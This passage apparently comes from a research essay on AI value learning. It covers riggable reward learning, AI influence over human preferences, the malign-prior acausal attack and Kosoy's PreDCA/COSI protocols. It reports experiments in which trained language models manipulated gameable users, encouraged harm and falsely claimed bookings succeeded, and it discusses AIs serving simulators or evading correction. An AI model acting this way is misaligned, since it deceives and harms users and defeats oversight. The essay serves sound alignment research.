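Under Bayes's rule, beliefs about facts satisfy this condition automatically. Someone who knows that tomorrow's forecast will convince her it is going to rain should already expect rain. Beliefs about values satisfy it only if the designers choose a suitable learning rule. An agent that satisfies it can still learn a great deal. Asking an honest question will move it from 50% to either 0% or 100%, but it can't predict which.

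This condition isn't quite strong enough. Suppose the agent makes the programmer read out the result of a coin flip, then believes what she says. The expected probability of each function is still 50%, but the agent ends up with a definite goal. Having that goal is worth 2 to the agent, as much as an honest answer, even though it has learned nothing about what she wants.

Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any further fact. For example, if the programmer would honestly have said "cake", the agent's expected probability for cakes should be 100% whatever it does. The coin flip would make it 50%, so it violates the condition. Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies this stronger condition, and thinks it may be too strict to be useful.

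### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong and three colleagues developed these ideas in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent can discover it but not affect it. In symbols, an uninfluenceable process has the form

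P(R | history) = Σ over environments of P(R | environment) × P(environment | history)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose a child asks one of his parents whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as his goal. Succeeding as a banker is easier, so he gets a reward of 10 for it if banking is his goal, but only 1 for succeeding as a doctor if medicine is his goal.

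| What the child believes about his parents | Learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, but he doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| His mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor" | Riggable |

If each parent's answer is independent, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents disagree, his choice of parent decides his career, so he isn't discovering a fact that was already settled.

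A riggable process can make an agent accept a sure loss. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. He still asks her, because he then expects 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1, although asking the father would have been better by the standards of either career. The paper proves that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a sure loss like this. Under any riggable process, the best policy will accept one after some relabelling of the reward functions (a change in which functions the answers point to).

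Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong if they are influenceable. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, it can swap the goals without swapping the sides, so that it will want its opponent's side to win. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

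The paper also proves that every unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, given a large enough set of possible environments. This is only partly reassuring, because the uninfluenceable process may have to learn strange reward functions. In the example of the child with independent parents, if both parents would say "banker", the process would learn one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

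### Two ways to remove the incentive

One way to remove the incentive to interfere is to define the agent's goal by what would have happened without its interference. Suppose people tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can then write one itself. It would gain nothing by doing this if people instead told it to maximise the function that somebody would have written had they never switched it on. Designs that infer values only from the past similarly keep the agent from influencing the evidence.

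*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* tests this repair on a small grid, where an agent can collect money as a banker or a stethoscope as a doctor. The right goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. Each step costs 0.1, and the father is nearer. The ordinary learner adopts the first answer it hears from either parent, while the repaired one uses what the mother would have said:

| Situation | True reward of the ordinary learner | True reward of the repaired learner |
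|---|---|---|
| Mother would say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first situation, the ordinary learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them and takes the money, because until it asks, it still values the money at half of 10. When the answers are unpredictable, it asks the father because he is closer.

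The repair requires exact definitions of terms like "asking" and "parent". It also conflicts with the goal, discussed in the last section, of letting people fix a bad learning rule later. A process that people can change while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence the change.

Armstrong's other repair compensates the agent for changes to its goal. When people switch its utility function from u to v, its new score is

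v − E(v if the switch happens) + E(u if it doesn't)

Suppose the agent expects to score 3 by causing deaths, and people switch its goal to making cakes. If it can make one cake, its new score is the number of cakes minus 1 plus 3, so it expects 3 either way and has no reason to encourage or resist the switch. But it also has no reason to protect the mechanism that lets people change its goal. Before a switch, it would sacrifice anything it will value afterwards for a tiny gain under its current goal.

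### Do assistance games meet the condition?

Armstrong suspected that assistance games would also produce manipulative learners. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to a man's home or his office, and the office trip uses more energy. If the right destination is by definition whatever he says when asked, the robot gains by making him say "home".

A critic replied that no sensible designer would set up an assistance game this way. In the usual model, the man's preference exists before the robot acts and partly causes what he says. A robot that knows it forced his answer won't treat the answer as evidence, and one that doesn't realise it can affect his answer has no reason to try. The critic could not construct a Bayesian agent between these two cases that would manipulate him, even if its model of him was wrong. The problem would arise only if designers wrote a rule that turned his words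 directly into a goal, or let his preference depend on the robot's actions.

Armstrong answered that making preferences independent of the agent's actions is hard, and that most proposals for value learning fail to do it. He also described a robot that assumes people are perfectly rational. If it threatens a man with a gun and tells him to report that he is as happy as possible, it will conclude that he loves being threatened.

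The critic is right that a Bayesian agent can't expect to shift its own average conclusion about a fact that was settled in advance, but this holds only within the agent's model. The robot with the gun may not have planned to change its mind about the man, but its own action has led it to a false conclusion, and it may now threaten him again because it thinks this will please him. So an assistance game removes one motive for manipulation but doesn't ensure that the robot interprets his answers correctly. It also assumes that his preferences stay fixed, so it doesn't settle what a robot should do if it can change them.

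### Signals, beliefs and values

An agent that learns from Alice could interfere with the *signal*, the message or reaction it receives from her, for example by forging her approval or threatening her into giving it. It could also change her *beliefs*, for example by telling her it booked a room when the booking failed, so that she sincerely approves of something that didn't happen. Or it could change her *values*, so that she knows all the facts and sincerely approves of something she would have objected to a year earlier.

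A better model of how people answer under pressure would help a system interpret a forced signal, and checking the booking records would expose a false belief. Changed values are harder to deal with because Alice's new answer may accurately report what she now wants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what its users want towards something commercially or politically useful, and then serves the new preferences.

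Carroll, Foote and colleagues ask whose values should count in such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

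In their model, a person has a changeable mental state that determines how she scores each event, and the AI's actions can affect that state. Suppose an AI can show a man conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at 100. After three showings the total is 100, so an AI that adds up his scores as they occur will convert him.

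Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, an AI that adds up scores in this way will cause the change whenever it plans far enough ahead. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a recommender that considers only the next click has an incentive to offer clickbait, which gets the click but loses the user's trust later.

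They compare eight ways to decide whose preferences count:

| Preferences that score each event | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at that moment | The AI converts Bob |
| The person's at the end | Only the changed preferences count, so the AI is free to change them |
| The person's at the start | The AI may stop her from changing her mind |
| Those she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
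| Hers at that moment, with the AI forbidden to alter how they develop | The AI may be unable to do much at all |
| Hers at that moment, with the AI planning one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still use clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and pursuing it may still change her |
| Every set she could come to have, none of which may fare worse than if the AI did nothing | Often the AI can only do nothing |

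An AI can change a person's preferences even while serving their original ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate it once he became one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

The numbers alone don't determine which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case could also describe influence that seems good, such as somebody getting him started on exercise, which he hated until then and now loves. Designers therefore have to either judge which kinds of influence are acceptable or settle for an AI that does very little. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

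### Training language models on users' reactions

Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to scoring by a person's final preferences, because people judge a response after it has had a chance to influence them. Experiments on language models trained this way test what happens when training rewards a system for a reaction it can influence. They don't test whether an agent in an assistance game would manipulate people, because these models are not explicit value learners.

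Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model to behave more as it had in the top sixteenth of conversations and less as it had in the bottom sixteenth. They used four settings, and harmful behaviour emerged in all of them:

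| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted encouragement |
| Booking tickets with a tool that always failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user, even on extreme views |

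At first, every simulated user would reward these responses. The researchers then ran the therapy setting with a mix of users, only some of whom were "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval. Even when just 2% were gameable, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

In that experiment, the model could use notes about each user's character to help identify who was gameable. When Williams and colleagues gave it identical starting information about both groups, it had to work this out from the conversation. In that version, 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. In another version, the notes distinguished the groups only by favourite colour, and the model learned to target gameable users faster than when the notes described them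 as gullible.

The remedies were only partly successful. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear, often failed to detect the problem.

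Williams and colleagues describe all this as exploiting flaws in users' feedback, not as making lasting changes to their preferences. The false booking confirmations clearly influence users' beliefs, but none of the experiments followed a user long enough to tell whether her values had changed.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) used three of these settings to train 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. Larger models generally exploited these users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in the advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72).

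To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Just telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to stop larger models from exploiting users more than smaller ones did. Larger models seem better both at heeding an explicit reason for caution and at noticing that a user's tone invites flattery. Safety training mattered too, since two medium-sized models without it exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Most safety tests did not predict which models would become harmful, although a sycophancy test did in the advice setting.

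Simulated users may not react as people do. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real people were less sycophantic than the models. When real people talked to models, sycophancy from either one encouraged it in the other, but models became less sycophantic when a simulated user became more so. The experiments with simulated users therefore show that training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this would happen with real people.

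Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did use real people's reactions. About one in a thousand of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a heart from a user. The researchers trained a model to predict these hearts, and then used its predictions as part of the reward for training new versions of the chatbot:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
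|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye in every message. Reducing the weight stopped the repeated goodbyes but eliminated most of the extra hearts. This behavior is far milder than encouraging theft, and Han and colleagues didn't measure whether the chatbot changed anyone's beliefs or values.

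Both retrained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on commercial chatbots, describes a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the answer that followed, so a model trained to predict their ratings favoured long answers over questions. The developers tried to train a chatbot directly on such predictions, but this failed, and they now use the predictions only to help rank candidate responses.

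## When a hypothesis changes whom the AI serves

A program that steers Alice's answers is still trying to serve Alice, but a value learner can also be wrong about who its principal is and therefore serve someone else.

Suppose the designers told the booking program to serve the account holder. At first it is 95% sure that this is Alice, who scores the guesthouse 10 and the station hotel 4. It gives the other 5% to her colleague Bob, who scores the guesthouse 2 and the station hotel 9. The expected scores are 9.6 for the guesthouse and 4.25 for the station hotel, so the program books the guesthouse. Then it finds the contract for the account, which Bob signed. Alice seems to have been borrowing his login. The probability that she is the account holder falls to 10%, and the expected scores become 2.8 for the guesthouse and 8.5 for the station hotel, so the program changes the booking. It would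 have done so at any probability below about 54%.

The program has learned nothing new about hotels or about anyone's tastes, and it is still following the same rule:

value of an action = Σ over hypotheses h of P(h | evidence) × U_h(action)

Each h is a hypothesis about the whole situation, including who the principal is. U_h(action) is the expected utility of the action, if h is true, to whoever is the principal under h. So evidence can change both the results the program expects from an action and whose utility function it uses to evaluate them.

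An agent with a fixed goal would change only its plans. If the program's goal were to get Alice a quiet room, it might pay with a different card because of Bob's contract, but it would still look for a quiet room.

The discovery also makes it harder for Alice to correct the program. In the off-switch game, the machine lets her decide because her decision depends on the utility it is trying to maximise. If that utility is Bob's, her "no" gives the program almost no information about it, so the program can understand her perfectly and still carry on.

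That is the right response if the account is Bob's. If Bob forged the contract, the program now works for a thief, although nobody has tampered with its goal. Designers can guard against ordinary impostors by having the program check passports and voices. But these checks provide no evidence against the hypothesis that somebody else's computer generated every passport and voice the program has observed.

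### The summoned being

Vanessa Kosoy's story about a summoned being, which prompted Byrnes's account of human motivation, describes an extreme case. The being wakes in a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards explain that monsters are gnawing through a weak spot in their cosmos, and that they have spent thirty years on a spell to summon someone clever enough to help. The being notices that it strongly wants to help whoever summoned it. It soon understands the world far better than the wizards do, and could now easily repair the damage.

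But the being wonders why it is itself and not one of the wizards or a milkmaid in some village. It works out which simple laws of physics produce civilisations and what those civilisations tend to want, a study that Kosoy calls "metacosmology". It concludes that many civilisations would have reason to simulate a world like this one from the viewpoint of the powerful newcomer, not the milkmaid. That would explain why it is the one in the circle. It therefore decides that the simulators are its true summoners, and sets out to give them what they want.

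The wizards lost their helper because the being, which still wanted to help its summoner, came to believe that someone else had summoned it. This can happen even if the simulators don't exist.

In an alternative ending, the being tries to predict how the simulators will later alter the world. A machine that only wanted paperclips could try to make the same prediction, and simulators could influence it by rewarding it with paperclips. But they would have to offer it something it wanted, whereas the being in the story works for them without any reward.

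### Why a simulation could be the simpler hypothesis

Kosoy's story illustrates an argument Paul Christiano published in 2016 about the Solomonoff prior, an idealised starting point for learning anything from data. The prior gives every computer program that could generate the learner's observations a weight of about 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits. The learner discards the programs whose output contradicts what it has observed and predicts with the rest. No computer can do this exactly, but theorists use it as a model of an ideal learner with a simplicity prior.

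These programs have to output the learner's own observations. A learner is called a Cartesian agent if its hypotheses are about its own inputs and outputs, as if it stood outside the world. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) contrasts this approach with science. Physicists call a theory simple when it has simple equations for things like particles and fields, but equations for the colour of each point on a physicist's retina would be very complicated.

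A Cartesian agent therefore needs a *bridge rule*, the part of a hypothesis that specifies where in the world the agent's observations come from. For an AI with a camera, the rule has to pick out a planet, a machine on it, the right wires in that machine, and a way to turn voltages into numbers. The laws of physics don't single out that location any more than the inside of a star, so specifying it takes extra bits.

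Simulators could make a shorter bridge rule possible. They could write the AI's observations into whichever part of their universe is easiest to describe, just as directions to the North Pole are shorter than directions to a particular flat in Lima. They would also choose to simulate AIs that make important decisions, which rules out most other possible viewpoints without making the rule longer. The simulators themselves need no separate description if they evolve naturally under the laws of their universe.

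Here is how the lengths might compare, with invented numbers:

| | Ordinary world | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 bits | 420 bits |
| Bridge rule | 150 bits | 100 bits |
| Total | 550 bits | 520 bits |

Suppose the simulation hypothesis is 30 bits shorter overall, even though the simulators' universe is more complicated than the ordinary one. If both hypotheses fit everything the AI has observed, the odds in favour of the simulation are about a billion to one (2^30). Thirty bits is less than a computer normally uses to store a four-letter word. Nobody knows how to calculate the real lengths, and the ordinary hypothesis could just as well be the shorter one.

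Simulators might run these simulations to gain influence in universes they can't reach. An AI in the ordinary world can't tell itself apart from its simulated copies. If it concludes that it is probably a copy and acts to please the simulators, they have influenced a world with which they have no physical contact. Researchers call this an *acausal attack*.

Kosoy thinks the problem arises for any Cartesian agent that favours simple explanations and is clever enough to work out metacosmology, so it doesn't depend on the oddities of the Solomonoff prior. A powerful AI has to favour simple explanations to learn anything, and she considers it very dangerous to rely on the AI not being clever enough. She therefore wants to drop the Cartesian form of the hypotheses.

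### Could a person reason this way?

To show that such beliefs can move people too, Kosoy asked Byrnes to imagine being highly confident that he and his family lived in a simulation. If he didn't stab his family, the simulators would send everyone to hell. If he did, they would all come back to life and go to heaven, so stabbing them would be for their own good.

But the man in this example still loves his family. The belief has changed his plans but not his goal, so he is more like the machine that wants paperclips than the summoned being. A closer human parallel to the summoned being would be a woman whose main aim is to obey God, and who converts to another religion. She might give up much of what she had been working for, while her wish to obey God stayed the same.

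Byrnes also found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind, because he would always wonder whether he should be thinking about metacosmology at all. Kosoy replied that he had this doubt because nobody knows metacosmology. If it explained the exact values of certain physical constants and no other theory could, it would have the sort of support that people accept in physics.

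Byrnes then asked why a clever AI would believe the simulation story if a clever person such as Kosoy would not. Kosoy answered that the evidence looks different from different positions. The being in the circle has some reason to think simulators would be interested in it, but the milkmaid has much less. An AI and its user could therefore know the same facts, reason equally well and still disagree about whether they were in a simulation.

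### What evidence can correct

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out that Solomonoff induction, given enough data, is guaranteed to predict as well as the best program in any world that a computer could simulate. In the long run, a false hypothesis can keep its influence only by predicting as well as the true one, so the simulators can't use it to steer anything.

In the example with a 30-bit lead, suppose the ordinary hypothesis gives the next event a 100% chance and the simulation hypothesis gives it a 50% chance. If the event happens, the lead shrinks by one bit. Thirty such events would reduce it to zero.

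Christiano replied that the simulators could save their interference for important decisions where the AI gets no feedback, or gets it too late. If the simulation hypothesis gives only a 1% chance of interference after each important decision, the AI would have to see about 2,070 of these decisions pass without interference before that hypothesis lost its lead. The guarantee limits the AI's total error, but even a single mistake within that limit could be one that nobody can recover from.

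Wentworth also noted that the guarantee fails if the world depends on the predictor's own output, as it does for any AI that acts on its predictions. He expected the problem to go away once researchers had a good theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Christiano didn't see how such a theory would make it go away.

A value learner faces a further problem, even if its predictions are accurate. If the simulators never interfere, their hypothesis makes no false predictions and keeps its whole lead forever. The being would still regard them as its summoners and try to work out what they wanted. It can learn from more data what will happen in the wizards' world, but not whose wishes count, because a perfect simulation of that world would produce the same data.

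*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why Cole Wyeth, who had been sceptical of the argument, came to accept it in part. He had assumed that if an ideal reasoner took the simulators seriously, people should too, so there was no attack. But Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it runs on a computer, so it treats it as improbable that its observations come from a robot and not from a dust cloud. People already know that anything that reasons about the universe is part of it. This seemingly mistaken judgement by Solomonoff induction could make the simulators' attack possible.

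Wyeth compares the argument to one for intelligent design: it is unlikely that you would be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you. Solomonoff induction may give this conclusion more weight than people would.

Even so, Wyeth lists many things that have to go right for the simulators. Their universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly quickly, because pointing to a very late moment in its history takes extra bits. They must care about influencing other universes and have plenty of spare computing power. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators who want different things. And the AI must be able to reason about all these simulators, even though it can't calculate the Solomonoff prior. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

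*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* records a related dispute about computing power. One critic held that the argument works only if understanding a prior well enough to exploit it takes much less computing power than using it. The critic thought such a gap might be possible but would be surprising. A defender replied that such gaps are common, since some algorithms for a problem are far more efficient than others.

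Christiano's own doubt is that an AI makes terrible use of its computing power if its learning method finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than the AI itself. Its designers would want to fix that anyway. Kosoy answered that the AI doesn't have to run the simulators' minds. The being in her story only reasons about what they would probably want.

### Weighing decisions by their stakes

David Matolcsi thinks the argument needs no Solomonoff prior. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, he imagines people who have built a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts what they will observe. Aliens are demanding territory, and the people ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they fight, and if they give in.

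By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and be glad it fought. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at a moment like this takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one. It also concludes that most simulators probably have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, and so would reward a recommendation to surrender by showing the Oracle a satisfied President. The Oracle therefore predicts that giving in will go better, and the people hand over their border planets.

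A farmer on one of those planets asks why anybody would simulate a poor farmer in such detail if they only wanted to influence the Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good point if the farmer existed. Like the milkmaid, the farmer has much less reason than the AI to believe in the simulation.

Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was to ask for a probability at all. In the real world, the decision affects the future of whole planets, while in a short simulation it affects almost nothing. Suppose there are a million simulated Oracles for each real one, but the real decision matters a trillion times as much as each simulated one. If the Oracle multiplied each probability by what was at stake, the real case would outweigh all the simulated ones combined by a million to one.

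Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to everyday life. While writing about simulations, Matolcsi thought it quite likely that the experience was a short simulation, perhaps ending with a thank-you message in the sky. But Matolcsi wouldn't bet $100 on seeing the message, because money is worthless to somebody about to be switched off. It makes sense to bet as if the world were real, because the winnings would be useful only if it is.

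This remedy works best for an agent whose goal stays the same under every hypothesis, but the summoned being's goal depends on who summoned it. It has to compare what the wizards stand to lose with what its help is worth to the simulators. That requires a common unit for the utility functions of different principals, which is the problem the wire agent had with paperclips and staples. At odds of a billion to one in favor of the simulators, the being would help the wizards only if their stakes counted for more than a billion times as much as the simulators'.

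Christiano made a similar point to Kosoy. An agent with a fixed utility function about the world can use induction only to predict the results of its actions, so it matters less which hypothesis best explains the agent's own experiences. But if designers define the utility function by applying induction to those experiences, for example to learn what a human wants, he thinks the agent is vulnerable again, with or without bridge rules.

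### Machines that imitate

An AI could avoid having a principal by just copying what people do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine and reject six arguments that a very advanced imitator could drive humanity extinct. One is Christiano's, which they call the "Cartesian Demon Argument". In an earlier version of the paper, they say that most of the six involve a subroutine inside the imitator that causes the harm.

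Their conclusion is about imitators, so it doesn't show that a value learner would be safe. A value learner is supposed to do better than the people it learns from, and if it has the wrong principal, it will serve that principal just as effectively as it would the right one.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* had already suggested that imitators ask for help whenever plausible models disagree about what the person would do. A value learner could similarly consult Alice whenever plausible hypotheses about its principal recommended different actions. But "plausible" needs a cut-off. If the true hypothesis has a probability of one in a billion, a cut-off of one in a million excludes it, and the program never asks. With a cut-off low enough to include it, the program would ask almost constantly, which was Kosoy's objection to Byrnes's proposal. Christiano gave 30 bits as roughly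 the largest disadvantage at which such methods could still work.

Several people who have developed the argument doubt that it matters much in practice. Christiano thinks it is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, and Matolcsi expects more ordinary problems with Oracles to come first. Wyeth isn't sure whether the question is relevant to alignment at all. Kosoy takes the threat more seriously and has designed a value learner around it.

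### Kosoy's proposal

Her protocol, PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), is meant to find the right principal even if the AI considers simulations. It has four main steps.

PreDCA uses hypotheses that describe the world from no particular viewpoint. They come from a theory that Kosoy and Appel developed in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* to replace Cartesian hypotheses. Each hypothesis covers both the physical world and the results of computations, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the physical world is running. Roughly speaking, if a robot would turn left when a certain program outputs 0 and right when it outputs 1, the world is running that program. The AI can find itself in the same way, by looking for its own code, so its hypotheses no longer need separate bridge rules.

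This means simulation hypotheses no longer benefit from a simpler bridge rule. Kosoy argues that they then lose their enormous advantage, because only the laws of physics remain to be explained, and a simulation doesn't normally explain those any better. Christiano agreed that this removes one advantage but thought the simulators might keep others.

PreDCA looks for the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing, which Kosoy calls *precursors*. Alice is one, because she could have left the program switched off. Under a simulation hypothesis, the simulators are precursors too, since they could have chosen not to run the simulation. PreDCA classifies the precursors and rejects any hypothesis in which one of them is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. If the being in the story had used PreDCA, it would have rejected the simulation hypothesis at this step, however short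 that hypothesis was.

The definition has a technical problem when a hypothesis already implies that Alice switched the program on, because supposing that she didn't contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests also checking vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave her choice open.

The AI's human precursors are the people who could have prevented it from existing, including its programmers' grandparents. Kosoy's first version served a combination of all of them. She later proposed to identify the user as the precursor causally closest to the AI. Alice sees everything the program puts on her screen, and the program quickly observes much of what she does in response. The grandparents have no such connection with it. The user has to be a precursor because otherwise the AI could build a new agent, place it in front of the screen and serve that agent instead.

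**The AI could infer what its user, Alice, wanted before it started running.** It can't change her past, so it gains nothing by manipulating her now. But it still has to reconstruct that past from what it can observe today.

To infer a person's utility function, the AI weighs how well her behaviour serves each candidate function against how complicated that function is. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) gives the example of a shopper who picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato. "Pick red things" explains these choices better than a function that lists the four items in order, because it is simpler.

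Kosoy believes that this kind of penalty answers Mindermann and Armstrong's argument that behaviour can't reveal what people want. Suppose it takes 500 bits to describe Alice's behaviour, and a randomly chosen program has a 1 in 2^500 chance of matching it exactly. The function "do exactly what Alice does" gets 500 points because a random program would so rarely satisfy it as well as she does, but it loses 500 for its length, which leaves 0. Now suppose that only one random program in 2^100 would get Alice as much sleep as she gets herself, and that "Alice should sleep well" takes 20 bits to describe. That function scores 100 minus 20, or 80. The upside-down Alice scores even lower than the flawless one, since almost any random program would be at least as good at keeping her awake.

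*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that the AI can probably infer a person's utility function almost perfectly only if she already pursues it almost perfectly, in which case she hardly needs help. For anyone else, errors in the inferred function could cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater ability.

### Gaps in the protocol

Kosoy had no concrete plan for the classifier that sorts the precursors. The classifier would need a rough model of what makes an agent human, which can't come from computer science alone. It would also have to work on an enormous variety of hypothetical simulators, some of which might closely resemble people.

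A real AI also can't examine every hypothesis, so it has to use shortcuts to search for good ones. Critics worry that a powerful search process could develop goals and favour hypotheses that serve those goals. The protocol inspects finished hypotheses, so it could miss this. Kosoy answers that the AI will use an algorithm that mathematicians can prove, or at least have good reason to believe, converges on the right hypothesis. Critics pointed out that nobody has such an algorithm yet, and that finding one may be much of the original problem.

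PreDCA doesn't solve the problem of fully updated deference either. Once the AI is confident that it has found its user and worked out her utility function, it will defer to her only as far as that function requires. If it picked the wrong user, the right one may be unable to stop it. Kosoy lists this among her main concerns, but she also considers corrigibility too vague to be a good target. She thinks good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would help, because people could check whom it had identified as its user before relying on it.

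The underlying theory also had a problem, which *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* calls the strongest objection to it. Under its "monotonicity principle", an agent could never prefer that a computation not run. An AI that followed the principle couldn't count a detailed simulation of someone in agony as worse than no simulation, although most people would. Kosoy has since reported a solution that seems satisfactory.

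### Agreement instead of a classifier

Kosoy later came to think that the classifier might be unnecessary. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents a revised protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, which she has since renamed Computational Superimitation (COSI). "Superimitation" means pursuing the same goals as another agent, but much more effectively. For each hypothesis, the AI follows these steps:

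1. Find all the agents in the world.
2. Identify the user by the tight loop of cause and effect between her and the AI.
3. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
4. Infer the user's utility function from her past.

It then chooses the course of action with the highest expected utility, counting the utility of whoever is the user under each remaining hypothesis. This is the formula from the hotel example with an added rule for deciding who counts as the principal.

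A classifier no longer has to flag the simulators as suspicious. To fool an AI that is watching Alice closely, the simulators would have to simulate Alice too, including how she and the AI respond to each other. The simulated Alice would then be the agent in the tight loop, so the AI would serve her even if it believed in the simulators. Under this approach, the being in Kosoy's story could remain convinced that it lived in a simulation and still repair the wizards' cosmos.

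Martín Soto asked whether simulators could place themselves closer to the AI than the user is. Kosoy replied that a faithful simulation can't loosen the loop between the AI and the user, so the user would still qualify. If the simulators also qualified, there would be two users and the AI would discard the hypothesis. She worried more about a crude simulation of Alice that was good enough to fool the AI but too simple to register as an agent. The AI might then need a looser definition of an agent.

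*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also aims for a stronger result. It calls an AI aligned if it maximises the user's utility function *according to the user's own beliefs*, updated on whatever extra evidence the AI has. A Cartesian AI can fail this test even if it has the right utility function, because it may believe in simulators that the user has no reason to believe in. Kosoy conjectures that two agents who use her theory, start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence will reach similar beliefs. Whoever simulated the AI would have to simulate the user too, so both would have the same reason to think they were in a simulation.

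Nobody has proved this conjecture, and even a proof might not apply to people. Kosoy says it is unclear whether humans reason like the agents in her theory or more like Cartesian ones. The AI's starting beliefs might also differ too much from the user's. More data would normally correct this difference, but the AI might make an irreversible mistake first.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the protocol as informal. Kosoy plans to develop the general theory of agents much further, then study simplified mathematical versions of the protocol, and only then attempt a realistic one. She has said, on behalf of herself and her research organisation, CORAL, that she hopes people will eventually build a superintelligent AI on COSI or a successor. She wants researchers to test its assumptions thoroughly first, both in theory and on scaled-down models. She would proceed without stronger confirmation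 only if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She supports a global moratorium that would bind her own group too.
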